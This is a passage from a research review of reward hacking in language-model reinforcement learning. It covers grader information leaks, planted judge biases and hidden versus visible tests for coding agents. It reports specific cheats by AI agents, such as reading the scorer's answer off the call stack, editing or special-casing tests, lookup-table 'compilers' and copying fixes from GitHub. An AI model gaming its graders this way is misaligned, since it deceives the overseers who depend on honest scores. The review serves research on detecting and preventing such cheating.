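bits, where p is the chance of passing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, use this formula to decide which tasks teach a policy most. A group with four passes in eight attempts gives 1.00 bit per attempt, one with two passes gives 0.81, and one with a single pass gives 0.54. At the 2 percent pass rate that some environment builders accept, the figure falls to 0.14.

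The number of attempts per task varies from run to run. In their mathematics runs, Zhu and colleagues used about 15,000 problems, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts each time a problem came up, so each problem had received roughly 18 graded attempts after 260 steps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run with eight attempts per prompt and 13.3 passes through the data, which gave each task about 106 attempts.

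Suppose a problem's answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which holds about 10 bits, and the policy can only guess. One pass/fail result yields 0.011 bits, so 18 guesses yield about 0.2 bits. The chance that at least one guess is right is 1.8 percent after 18 guesses and 10 percent after 106. For a yes/no question, the first attempt reveals the answer, because a fail means the other answer is right. Partial credit on ten separate questions can reveal several of the answers over a few visits. These are upper limits, since the policy keeps only what the update writes into its weights. For a pass/fail reward on a hard problem, the leak depends mostly on luck, because a lone correct guess receives the largest advantage in its group and the policy may repeat it when the problem returns.

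A gap between training and validation scores is weak evidence that a policy has recovered hidden answers. In the formal verification run, the training reward ended at 0.752, while the validation reward fell from a best of 0.581 to 0.539. A program verifier supplied that reward, so there was no answer key to memorise. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RLoop*, call this pattern "RL overfitting" and trace it to policies that specialise too narrowly and forget other kinds of solution. To detect recovered answers, a lab would have to change the hidden answers while keeping the tasks similar, and see whether the score dropped.

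### Secrets that many tasks share

By the same counting, the policy can much more quickly learn a regularity that holds across tasks, such as a judge's preference for long answers or a parser's acceptance of empty files.

Suppose a habit raises the chance of passing from 49 to 51 percent on every task, and half of all attempts show it. Distinguishing this 2-point difference from chance at three standard errors takes about 22,500 attempts. The run by Zarov and colleagues initially made 3,200 attempts per step, so seven steps would be enough. If the habit helped on only one task, the policy would have at most about 96 attempts to learn from, and the habit would have to raise the chance of passing by around 31 points to be as clearly distinguishable from chance.

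If the habit starts out rare, appearing in 1 percent of attempts, the same test needs about 570,000 attempts, close to the lower estimate for the whole run. But training reinforces the habit before the evidence is statistically significant. Each update makes the habit slightly more common on average, which makes the evidence build up faster.

This comparison between answers specific to one task and regularities common to many is inferred from counts rather than measured. It treats attempts as independent and ignores how easily a network can represent each kind of secret. A direct test would plant both kinds in the same training run, with the same effect on reward, and record when the policy began to exploit each. Experiments in which the judge has a planted bias cover only regularities common to many tasks.

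Replacing a pass/fail reward with a coarser one does little to protect against a flaw that appears in 30,000 tasks, because the number of attempts makes up for the lost detail. Fixing the flaw is the only defence that remains effective as attempts accumulate.

### The cost of coarse rewards

Coarse rewards also slow down honest learning. The grader returns one number, and a designer can't make it informative about the task without making it informative about the hidden tests. Zhu and colleagues steer training towards a pass rate of 50 percent because the reward is most informative there, but a pass/fail reward can also leak the most about the hidden tests at that rate.

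At a pass rate of 2 percent, about 72 percent of groups of 16 contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. In Zhu and colleagues' baseline coding runs, only 26 to 31 of the 64 groups in a batch contained both passes and failures. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy rewarded by an exact check of its working improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on held-out problems over 150 steps. When only the final outcome was rewarded, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, and the policy finished at 0.714. The paper attributes this to the combination of verifier and training method, so a method that can learn from groups whose attempts all score the same might do better.

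The Ladder would be even worse as a training reward, since it returns the same score until the policy beats its previous best. It suits decisions that people make between runs. A team that compares fifty checkpoints on one hidden benchmark is in the same position as a Kaggle contestant, and could set the benchmark to report only clear improvements.

### A query budget

When an agent can submit work and see a result before its final answer, the designer can limit the number of submissions and the detail of each reply. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (Shrivastava, 2026) proposes this for university courses in which students may use AI freely. A server runs each submitted program on a hidden development benchmark, and every student gets the same number of queries. The server returns only coarse information, such as a pass or fail, a broad score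 band or a leaderboard position. It does not reveal hidden inputs, expected outputs or errors on single cases. A separate hidden benchmark decides the final grade.

The leak is at most the number of queries times the bits per reply. Ten queries with eight possible replies each reveal at most 30 bits, however much computing a student does between them. Those bits concern the development benchmark, so they help with the final grade only if they also describe the kind of workload that both benchmarks contain. Shrivastava accepts that this could happen, and says the instructor must restrict the feedback further or change the design if testers using AI alone can infer enough about the hidden workload to earn extra credit. The weakest part is the leaderboard position, because Zheng showed that exact ranks let two cooperating accounts correct one answer at a time. A small query budget limits that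 attack, and showing broad bands instead of exact ranks would weaken it. The proposal is a position paper with no results yet, and its first use is planned at Rice University in autumn 2026.

An environment for coding agents can apply the same limits within a rollout. The answer key to ten hidden multiple-choice questions with four options each contains 20 bits. If the agent may submit ten times and sees the number of correct answers each time, the replies can carry up to 35 bits, enough in principle to reveal the whole key. If it sees only pass or fail, it can test only ten of the 1,048,576 possible keys. These limits fail if the replies also include text from the tests, as error messages do in some environments.

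A query budget is harder to impose across rollouts, because each reward is a response to a query and training needs hundreds of thousands of them. A designer can still limit how many rewards depend on the same secret by drawing fresh test inputs or, for tasks with fixed answers, by capping how often each task is reused, which requires more tasks.

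## Judges with planted biases that models learn from reward alone

If the counts in the previous section are right, a policy should learn a habit that earns reward on many tasks much sooner than an answer that earns reward on only one. To watch such a habit form, several groups have planted a quirk in the scoring that the policy can learn only from its rewards. Because they know what they planted, they can record the step at which the policy starts to use it.

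### A judge with one known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment for this, CHERRL. They train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO. In some runs it follows instructions from a dataset named VerInstruct, and in others it answers medical questions from HealthBench. Two instances of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, judge each answer. One marks it against a rubric and gives a score J between 0 and 1. The other looks only for the planted feature and returns b = 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

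R = J + αb, with α = 0.5 in the main runs.

An ordinary judge has many biases, and nobody can observe the true quality of an answer, so it is hard to tell whether a rising score means better work. CHERRL records J separately from the bonus, which shows whether a rise comes from J or from the bonus. Two of the researchers also marked answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from J by 0.095 on average.

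The planted biases favoured particular words ("empower" on VerInstruct, "feel free" on HealthBench), warm closing phrases, praise of the answer within the answer, and a rigid three-part layout. Each of the eight runs paired one bias with one of two datasets. In six runs the policy learned the bias, and R kept rising while J levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues date the onset to the first step at which the average gap between R and J passes a threshold of about 0.1 and the feature appears in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common step.

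| Dataset and favoured feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct, warm closings | none | not given |
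| HealthBench, three-part layout | none | not given |

The odds ratio divides the odds of seeing the feature in a good answer (J above 0.5) by the odds of seeing it in any other answer. Self-praise was much less common in good answers, and it took longest to spread. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy learns a bias sooner when the favoured feature already accompanies good work, because training then reinforces both together. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only six runs. When they repeated two of the settings with α at 0.3 and at 1.0, the layout bias had the higher odds ratio but the later onset both times, the opposite of what their conclusion predicts.

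A larger bonus made the bias appear earlier, but a small one was enough to produce it. On HealthBench, the word bias appeared at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0.

The model also lost some ability because of the hacking. It scored 42.8 on HealthBench before reinforcement learning. Training with the clean judge alone raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

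The hacking was hard to detect from individual answers. Wang and colleagues had a language model read samples from 16 separate training steps, including the policy's reasoning, and it missed the hacking in three of the six runs. An agent that could compare early answers with late ones, without seeing either judge, found it in all six.

### A bonus for the word "Tuesday"

The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reduce the same idea to a scale that almost anyone can afford. Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing and software for training models, puts the cost at $0.64 and the time at 30 minutes. The policy is Llama 3.2 1B, which trains for 100 updates on batches of 128 responses. Its reward mixes a visible score V for the task with a hidden score H, which is 1 if the response contains a secret word and 0 otherwise:

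R = (1 − w)V + wH.

In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. In the run rewarding "Tuesday", which has no natural place in such a story, the share of stories containing the word rose from 0.16 percent before training to 47.7 percent after 100 updates. The stories changed to accommodate the word, and "iron" became 20 percentage points more common although it was not rewarded.

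Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate above zero is safe, and that a lower rate only delays the takeover. The lowest rates are rough, though, because they correspond to one, two or three appearances in 640 stories, and Prime Intellect reports a single figure for each word.

### Growth by a fixed factor

A small model shows why a rare habit can take over so quickly. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded behaviour by a fixed factor m, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a behaviour with probability p. After t updates the odds are m^t times what they were, so they reach even after

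t = ln(1/odds₀) / ln m

updates. With m = 1.1 and starting odds of 1 in 10,000, t is 9.21/0.0953, or about 97. The behaviour stays below 1 percent for the first 48 of those updates, and a lab that read a few dozen rollouts during that time would probably see nothing. By update 145 it is at 99 percent. Starting ten times rarer adds only 24 updates.

In one CHERRL run, on HealthBench, the favoured words spread at almost exactly this rate. They appeared in 20 percent of answers at step 93, 40 percent at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111, so their odds grew by a factor of about 1.10 per step. The three-part layout on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, a factor of 1.004 per step. Qwen3-4B has difficulty producing that layout. When explicitly prompted for it, the model succeeded in 66 percent of attempts, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

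Prime Intellect's words also fail to share one factor:

| Secret word | Share of stories before training | Updates to reach 50% | Implied factor per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at 100) | 1.07 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 1.14 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 1.13 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 1.26 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 1.25 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | none |

The rare words grew more slowly because training can push a behaviour up only when the policy samples it. For a single yes/no choice, plain policy-gradient training changes the log odds on average by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This is 2,500 times smaller at p = 0.0001 than at p = 0.5, so the factor by which training multiplies the odds starts close to 1 and grows as the behaviour spreads. "Tuesday" started at a tenth of the rate of "Midnight". It would take 1.6 times as long to reach half if the factor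 were fixed, and about nine times as long under the plain gradient. It took more than 5.5 times as long, so real training fell between the two.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, replace the fixed factor with one that depends on what the policy has just sampled. They recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole. In most of the runs, the prompt named a function that would test the solution but never showed it, and a policy that wrote its own version of the function could pass with wrong code. For each problem, their simulator tracks Δ, the change that training has made to the log odds of cheating:

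Δ_{t+1} = (1 + ηA_t)Δ_t + ηb_t,

where η is the learning rate. (The full version also smooths the updates over time.) A fixed factor is the special case in which A is zero and b never changes. In the simulator both depend on how each sampled attempt scored against the rest of its group, and on which problems the attempts came from, because cheating that pays on one problem also becomes more likely on others. The policy therefore doesn't have to discover the loophole separately for each task.

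The starting rate of cheating was a poor predictor of its onset, the point when it reached half of all attempts. Some models that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with identical settings differed. Using five real runs to predict the median onset of five more gave an average error of 24 percent, while the simulator, which was based only on runs of the smaller model, had an error of 11 percent. Onset came earlier with more attempts per problem, probably because a rare cheat was then more likely to appear in some group of attempts.

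### Competition from honest work

How fast a habit grows also depends on what else the policy could do to raise its score. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, a tiny bonus can count as much as a large one. If 16 answers would all get the same score without the bonus, and one of them gets a bonus of 0.01, its advantage is 3.87, the same as with a bonus of 0.5. If the scores without the bonus have a standard deviation of 0.3, the bonus of 0.01 adds only about 0.03 to the advantage.

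Prime Intellect's results fit this. Using "silver" as the secret word, it changed only how the visible part of the task was scored:

| Visible task | Honest score during training | Updates until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
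| Average of all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The secret word, "silver", spread fastest where honest effort couldn't improve the score, either because the task was too hard or because the policy had already mastered it. Attempts to block the word could make it spread further or sooner. When Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", every response with "silver" broke it, but the rule also made honest scores harder to raise, and the word spread further. With a system message telling the model not to write about metals, "silver" began spreading rapidly at update 41, compared with update 64 without the message. A 3-billion-parameter model showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

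In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that easier coding problems slowed reward hacking and lowered its final rate, which was no higher after 800 steps than after 400. This seems to contradict the finding that tasks the policy has mastered are vulnerable. The difference may lie in how the hack is rewarded. Prime Intellect's secret word adds to the reward of an honest answer, so it still raises the reward after the policy has learned to solve the task. In a coding environment like that of Deng and colleagues, a cheat and a correct solution get the same reward, so a policy that can already solve the problem gains nothing by cheating. Biases in a judge usually add to the reward, as the secret word does, so easy tasks offer less protection against them.

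### Behaviour the policy never samples

The best argument for keeping a scoring quirk secret is that training can't reinforce what the policy never does. If a behaviour has probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Over the 12,800 responses in one of Prime Intellect's runs, a 1-in-10,000 behaviour has a 72 percent chance of appearing and a 1-in-a-million behaviour has a 1.3 percent chance. In the much larger run by Zarov and colleagues, the 1-in-a-million behaviour would have a 47 to 94 percent chance.

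A model would not find a bonus for a particular string of ten random letters from reward alone, since there are 1.4 × 10^14 such strings. But judges tend to favour things that people also like, such as length, flattery and a confident tone, and language models already write like that some of the time. Keeping a bias secret works if it is as hard to guess as a cryptographic key, but few natural biases are.

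Keeping the bias secret may have worked in the two CHERRL runs where the policy never learned it. Wang and colleagues suspect that warm closings are too rare in VerInstruct answers, and three-part layouts too rare in medical answers, for the policy to have found them in time. They expect that the policy would find both with longer training, but they haven't tested this.

Models also fail to find some exploits when the environment offers clues. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The problem text contains hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The researchers trained mostly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the mix of exploits, the number of turns and the training settings. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, they learned to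 cheat very slowly or not at all. Some of the apparent cheating was honest, buggy code that passed weak tests.

The choice of model may explain part of this. After fine-tuning on 371 examples covering half of the exploit types, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used exploits from the other half in about 25 percent of cases without being prompted to cheat. Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5 percent. If one family of models doesn't learn to hack, that is therefore only weak evidence that another won't.

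In a follow-up, EleutherAI counted exploits while they were still rare. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some exploit types and tested it on others. At the first checkpoint, the model cheated in about 3 of every 10,000 attempts. Four of the test exploits did not appear at all at the early checkpoints, but by the last one the model used them in 44 percent of attempts. Their early rate may not have been zero, because seeing none in about 4,000 attempts is compatible with a rate of nearly 0.08 percent. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but it suggests that rarity doesn't fully protect against exploits, since a behaviour too rare to sample can still become common if training strengthens related behaviour.

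Most of the early exploits also looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 percent came with reasoning that had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17 percent later. A policy can thus start to gain reward from a flaw before its reasoning mentions one.

### Examples from earlier training

Earlier training can give a model a habit that it would not learn from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning on their Countdown-Code task, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target and can edit both its solution file and the test file. Only two learned to cheat.

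The team then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of the examples cheated, because the team had kept every example that passed the tests. Qwen3-8B, like Qwen2.5-7B, went on to cheat on most problems. Llama 3.1 8B almost never did, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. A small share of cheating examples can thus be enough to lead some models to cheat on most problems, but not every model. In further runs with three smaller models and a fixed set of 2,000 examples, cheating began later when 5 percent of the examples cheated than when 10 or 20 percent did.

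The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, nearly always rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, did not change the test file but replaced the target with a number it could reach.

Both cheats need files that the policy can edit, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the tests would block the route they studied. Fine-tuning could also prepare a policy to exploit a hidden judge if the examples came from a model that had already learned to please a similar judge. Text describing a judge's biases might do the same, as a later section discusses. In Countdown-Code, when the team removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, the model almost never cheated in the same reinforcement learning run and ended up solving about 78 percent of the problems honestly.

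## Hiding tests and scoring code from coding agents

Hidden tests would have blocked the file edits that Khalifa and colleagues studied. Other groups have examined how well hiding tests prevents cheating by coding agents, which are models that work on software with tools such as a command line and a file editor. Most of their evidence comes from evaluating agents after training, so the rates of cheating may not be the same during training.

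### An early comparison of two task sets

In June 2025, the nonprofit METR published an early comparison in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. An early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST and about 30 percent on RE-Bench, two sets of tasks in software and AI research. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass, and may also have made the model more likely to think of bypassing it.

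In one task, o3 exploited its access to the scorer when it had to write a fast GPU program. The scorer computed the correct answer first, then compared the program's output with it. o3's program searched up the call stack until it found that answer, then returned it. The program also disabled the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure the running time.

METR offers two other explanations for the difference between the task sets. The RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and they use different scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. METR also searched for cheating differently. On HCAST, a second model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. On RE-Bench, staff looked at unusually high scores, then read every run in the three task families where this had exposed cheating. People find more cheating when they read more carefully, but that probably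 doesn't explain a factor of 43, because when METR tried both methods on the same runs of another model, the flagging model caught four of the five known cases.

### The same tasks with different access

A cleaner test changes agents' access to the tests and keeps the tasks the same. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this with 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues whose tests are normally hidden. It altered the tests to contradict the written task. In the calendar example, a "one-off" change would make the test for February 1900 expect 27 days instead of 28. A "conflicting" change would add a test expecting 27 and keep the one expecting 28. The instructions told agents to follow the task description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passed had almost certainly cheated.

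By default, the agents could read and edit the tests, and under these conditions GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the conflicting tasks and 76 percent of the one-off tasks. The averages in the first row below cover all the models.

| Agent's access to the tests | Passes on conflicting tasks | Score on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | 38% | 83% |
| Read only | Lower, but cheating continued | Close to the score with full access |
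| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

The near-zero figure is partly a result of the experiment's design. An agent that has never seen the test for February 1900 has no reason to return 27, however willing it is to cheat. The experiment counts only successful cheating, so an agent that tried to cheat and failed would be counted as honest. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the few remaining passes with hidden tests seemed to come from solutions written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

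The lower score on the original tasks is a drawback, since a programmer who can run the tests can find and fix mistakes. But part of the drop could come from preventing cheating. The team ran a monitor over successful attempts at the original tasks, read some of the attempts it flagged, and found that most of those they read involved cheating. The 83 percent score therefore included some passes obtained by cheating, which hiding the tests would remove.

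In the read-only condition, the scorer restored the original test files before running them. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that required only reading the tests. They wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time, or changed how values were compared for equality. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a class of error codes that compared equal to any string.

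Cheating also fell when the tests stayed visible but the instructions changed. On contest problems with conflicting tests, a strict prompt telling the model to stop and report bad tests cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85 percent to 1 percent, and o3's to 33 percent. On the SWE-bench tasks, where the strict prompt was the default, a looser one raised GPT-5's rate only from 54 to 66 percent. Letting the agent end a task by flagging it for a human lowered the rate from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but did much less for Opus 4.1. METR had less success with prompts. On one RE-Bench task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs after being told not to.

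Prompts are also a weaker remedy in training. If the grader rewards passing, an attempt that ignores the prompt's instructions and passes gets a higher reward than one that follows them and stops without passing. Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to exploit them, whether or not the policy follows instructions.

The experiments also bear on METR's other explanations for the difference in cheating rates between HCAST and RE-Bench. Giving agents a fuller set of tools raised the cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks, so scaffolding could explain some of the difference. METR also suggested that agents cheat more on harder tasks, but in the experiments they cheated more on altered versions of easier tasks. METR could still be right about solvable tasks, because the altered tasks have no honest solution at any difficulty.

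### What held-out tests catch

Designers can also show the agent some tests and hide the rest, as in the calendar example. Two benchmarks have used this approach, with different conclusions about how much the hidden tests reveal.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test would group the rows of a joined table.

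Every model tested scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the worst case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced a C "compiler" that looked up each program in a 2,900-line table and printed the stored output. Codex had built the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it used only the visible score.

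If the reward were the share of tests passed, the table would score 0.44 higher than the real compiler on the visible tests and 0.43 lower on the held-out tests. A policy would therefore learn to write the table if trained on the visible tests and the compiler if trained on the held-out tests. This is the best argument for hidden tests in training, although Zhao and colleagues did no training.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and never built the shared parts needed to make them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but they acknowledge that failures like this are not deliberate.

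Showing the agents more tests did not reliably help. When the team added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. The agents seem to have lacked information on the database task and ability on the others.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used much smaller tasks, 154 hard problems from programming contests. They held back a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, and left the rest in a file the agent could read and edit. They ran three commercial coding agents and compared the held-out tests with language models that checked the submitted code for cheating.

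Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test. Seven were cheats, three used shortcuts that worked only on some inputs, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. The held-out tests also missed three shortcut solutions from Claude Code, which passed everything. Some of Claude Code's attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out scores would not have flagged them. On the 145 problems with fair tests, GPT-5 as a judge had one false positive and, as far as the team could tell, missed no cheats. The team concluded that held-out tests added little to what the judges found.

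Much of the disagreement comes from how each benchmark chose its held-out tests. Suppose a problem has 30 tests, only one of which reveals a certain bug. If nine tests are held back at random, there is a 30 percent chance that they include the revealing one. Otherwise the agent sees the failure and can deal with it, honestly or not. No split of the suite can expose a bug that none of its tests reveal. Zhao and colleagues instead wrote new tests for behaviour that the visible ones left out.

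An earlier study in the same paper fits this explanation. Agents optimised GPU code against a visible speed test, while the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with that code. In 73.8 percent of cases, the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The same happened in 46.8 percent of cases on a benchmark of algorithm problems, where the visible score used a subset of the test cases and the hidden score used all of them. The two kinds of problem also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

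The benchmarks also had different purposes. Gabor and colleagues studied what held-out tests add once a judge has read the code, and there were few cheats to find. A judge that reads the code of the separate database features would find nothing dishonest in them, yet the held-out tests show that the database does not work. Whether the software works matters more for training, because the reward has to depend on it. Agents in an evaluation have also had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. If the judge's verdict became the reward, a policy could learn them in the same way as the planted biases described earlier.

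The two approaches agree on the most obvious cheats. On EVILGENIE's problems with fair tests, no submission that depended on cheating passed every held-out test. In the closest case to an exception, Gemini edited the test script but also wrote a correct program.

### Cheating with the tests hidden

An agent that can't see the tests can still guess about them when it decides what to submit. Some agents did this in the Qwen Team's training rollouts, and *The Verification Horizon* calls it "evaluator-aware patching". In one example, an agent had changed a test file in a Go project and was deciding whether to restore it. Restoring it would make the project's tests fail, so the agent considered whether the grader had already patched the tests or would run its own.

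The rollouts that showed this guessing behaviour passed 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for all rollouts. Agents may guess more when they are stuck, which would lower the pass rate of these rollouts even if the guesses did no harm. The average also matters less because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a guess that turns out right on some tasks can be reinforced there even if it is wrong on most others.

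Agents also look for answers that aren't there. On one of METR's tasks, which involved writing programs for coding contests, the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were somewhere in its environment and wrote code to read them. The evaluators still counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit the model might have picked up in training.

Hiding the tests also does not stop an agent from finding the answer elsewhere. SWE-bench hides its tests, but the original fixes are on GitHub. The Qwen Team trained the model Qwen-Turbo with reinforcement learning and evaluated it on three versions of the benchmark. They also trained it with a monitor, which searched each rollout for shortcuts such as opening the original fix and reduced the reward when it found one.

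| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that took a flagged shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had the higher total score, but more than two fifths of its passes involved a shortcut. Anyone who looked only at the hidden tests would have picked the wrong model. However, the monitor that measured the improvement was also used to penalise the model during training. The team kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to its list as training went on, which makes undetected cheating less likely, but some of the fall from 37.8 percent could still come from shortcuts the monitor did not recognise.

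A model's rate of cheating varies so much between settings that a single figure means little. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 0.7 percent of the contest problems with fair tests in EVILGENIE. Gabor and colleagues cite a later METR evaluation that found cheating in 18 of GPT-5's 789 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench, or 2.3 percent. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting tasks of Zhong and colleagues. In EVILGENIE, where the rate was lowest, the agent could read and edit most of the tests but could usually solve the problem honestly, so visible tests alone do not lead to frequent cheating.

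### Correct work that hidden tests reject

Hidden tests can require things that the task never mentions. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, gives several examples, all from tasks built automatically from GitHub projects. The whole instruction for one task was "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for two bitwise operators. Another task was to write code to delete a dataset, and its test required an output message containing a typo from the original program. A third described a failure to import a package when an optional component was missing, but its tests checked unrelated physics calculations.

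An agent that could read the test would copy the typing error, but one that couldn't would have to make the same mistake by chance. In training, every honest attempt would probably fail. An attempt that copied the original fix from the internet would include the typing error and pass. If no other attempt in its group passed, it would get the largest possible advantage. A hidden test with an unstated requirement can therefore reward the shortcut that the designer wanted to prevent.

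If a flawed test is visible, cheating becomes the obvious way to pass it. Nine of the problems in EVILGENIE had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the simplest input its test accepted only (20250126, 1), although 1 paired with any other allowed number was also valid. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 problems, none of the three did so more than 2.1 percent of the time. Gabor and colleagues point out that some of this hard-coding is arguably reasonable, since a program that returns the one pair the test accepts can still solve the problem correctly.

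Hiding a flawed test prevents that kind of hard-coding, so the damage in training is often limited to wasted attempts. But if every attempt fails, the designer may think the task is hard when the test is actually flawed. In the Qwen Team's data, tasks that no attempt solved were much more likely to be badly made than tasks that most attempts solved.

Flawed tests are common even in benchmarks that people have checked by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but those 82 problems alone make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500.

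Some hidden requirements are harder to classify because the task implies them without stating them. Zhao and colleagues ran their C tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a separate project. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which a C compiler should reject but this one accepted. Anyone who knows C would call the held-out tests fair, but the tests used during the compiler's development had contained only valid programs.

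Designers can reduce the problem by checking whether a task and its tests match before training on it. The Qwen Team gave this job to an agent that could explore each project, run commands and read the tests. The agent judged whether instructions were clear more reliably than whether the tests matched them. Its best F1 score for judging the match, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 against human labels. Showing the agent the original fix improved these judgments, and a lab can do that safely because this agent is not the one being trained. After the team removed the tasks that the agent marked as poor, reinforcement learning gave better results on two of three SWE-bench versions and about the same on the third.

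## An audit of 147 training environments during a reinforcement learning run

The coding agents in the previous section mostly cheated in evaluations, where cheating could not change their weights. *Avalon-M1*, by Zarov and colleagues, includes an unusually detailed record of graders leaking during training. Their company, General Reasoning, checked all 147 environments throughout the run. The team merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories and also changed the software the environments share.

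### How the team looked for leaks

The team audited the environments before training, but it first found many kinds of leak in the policy's own rollouts. Every one to three days it examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, reducing each to a record of its tool results, its errors and the reason it ended. It then ran four kinds of check on:

- Events that should never happen, such as a session with two final grades or a reward that is not a finite number.
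- Sessions lost to failures in the environment or the infrastructure.
- Signs of known cheats, such as commands that read grader files, reached past the task's starting commit or downloaded from code-hosting sites.
- Scores. A large cluster of sessions at exactly one score usually means that a constant answer earns it. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team also rebuilt the submitted work from the log of edits and checked what it did.

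The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

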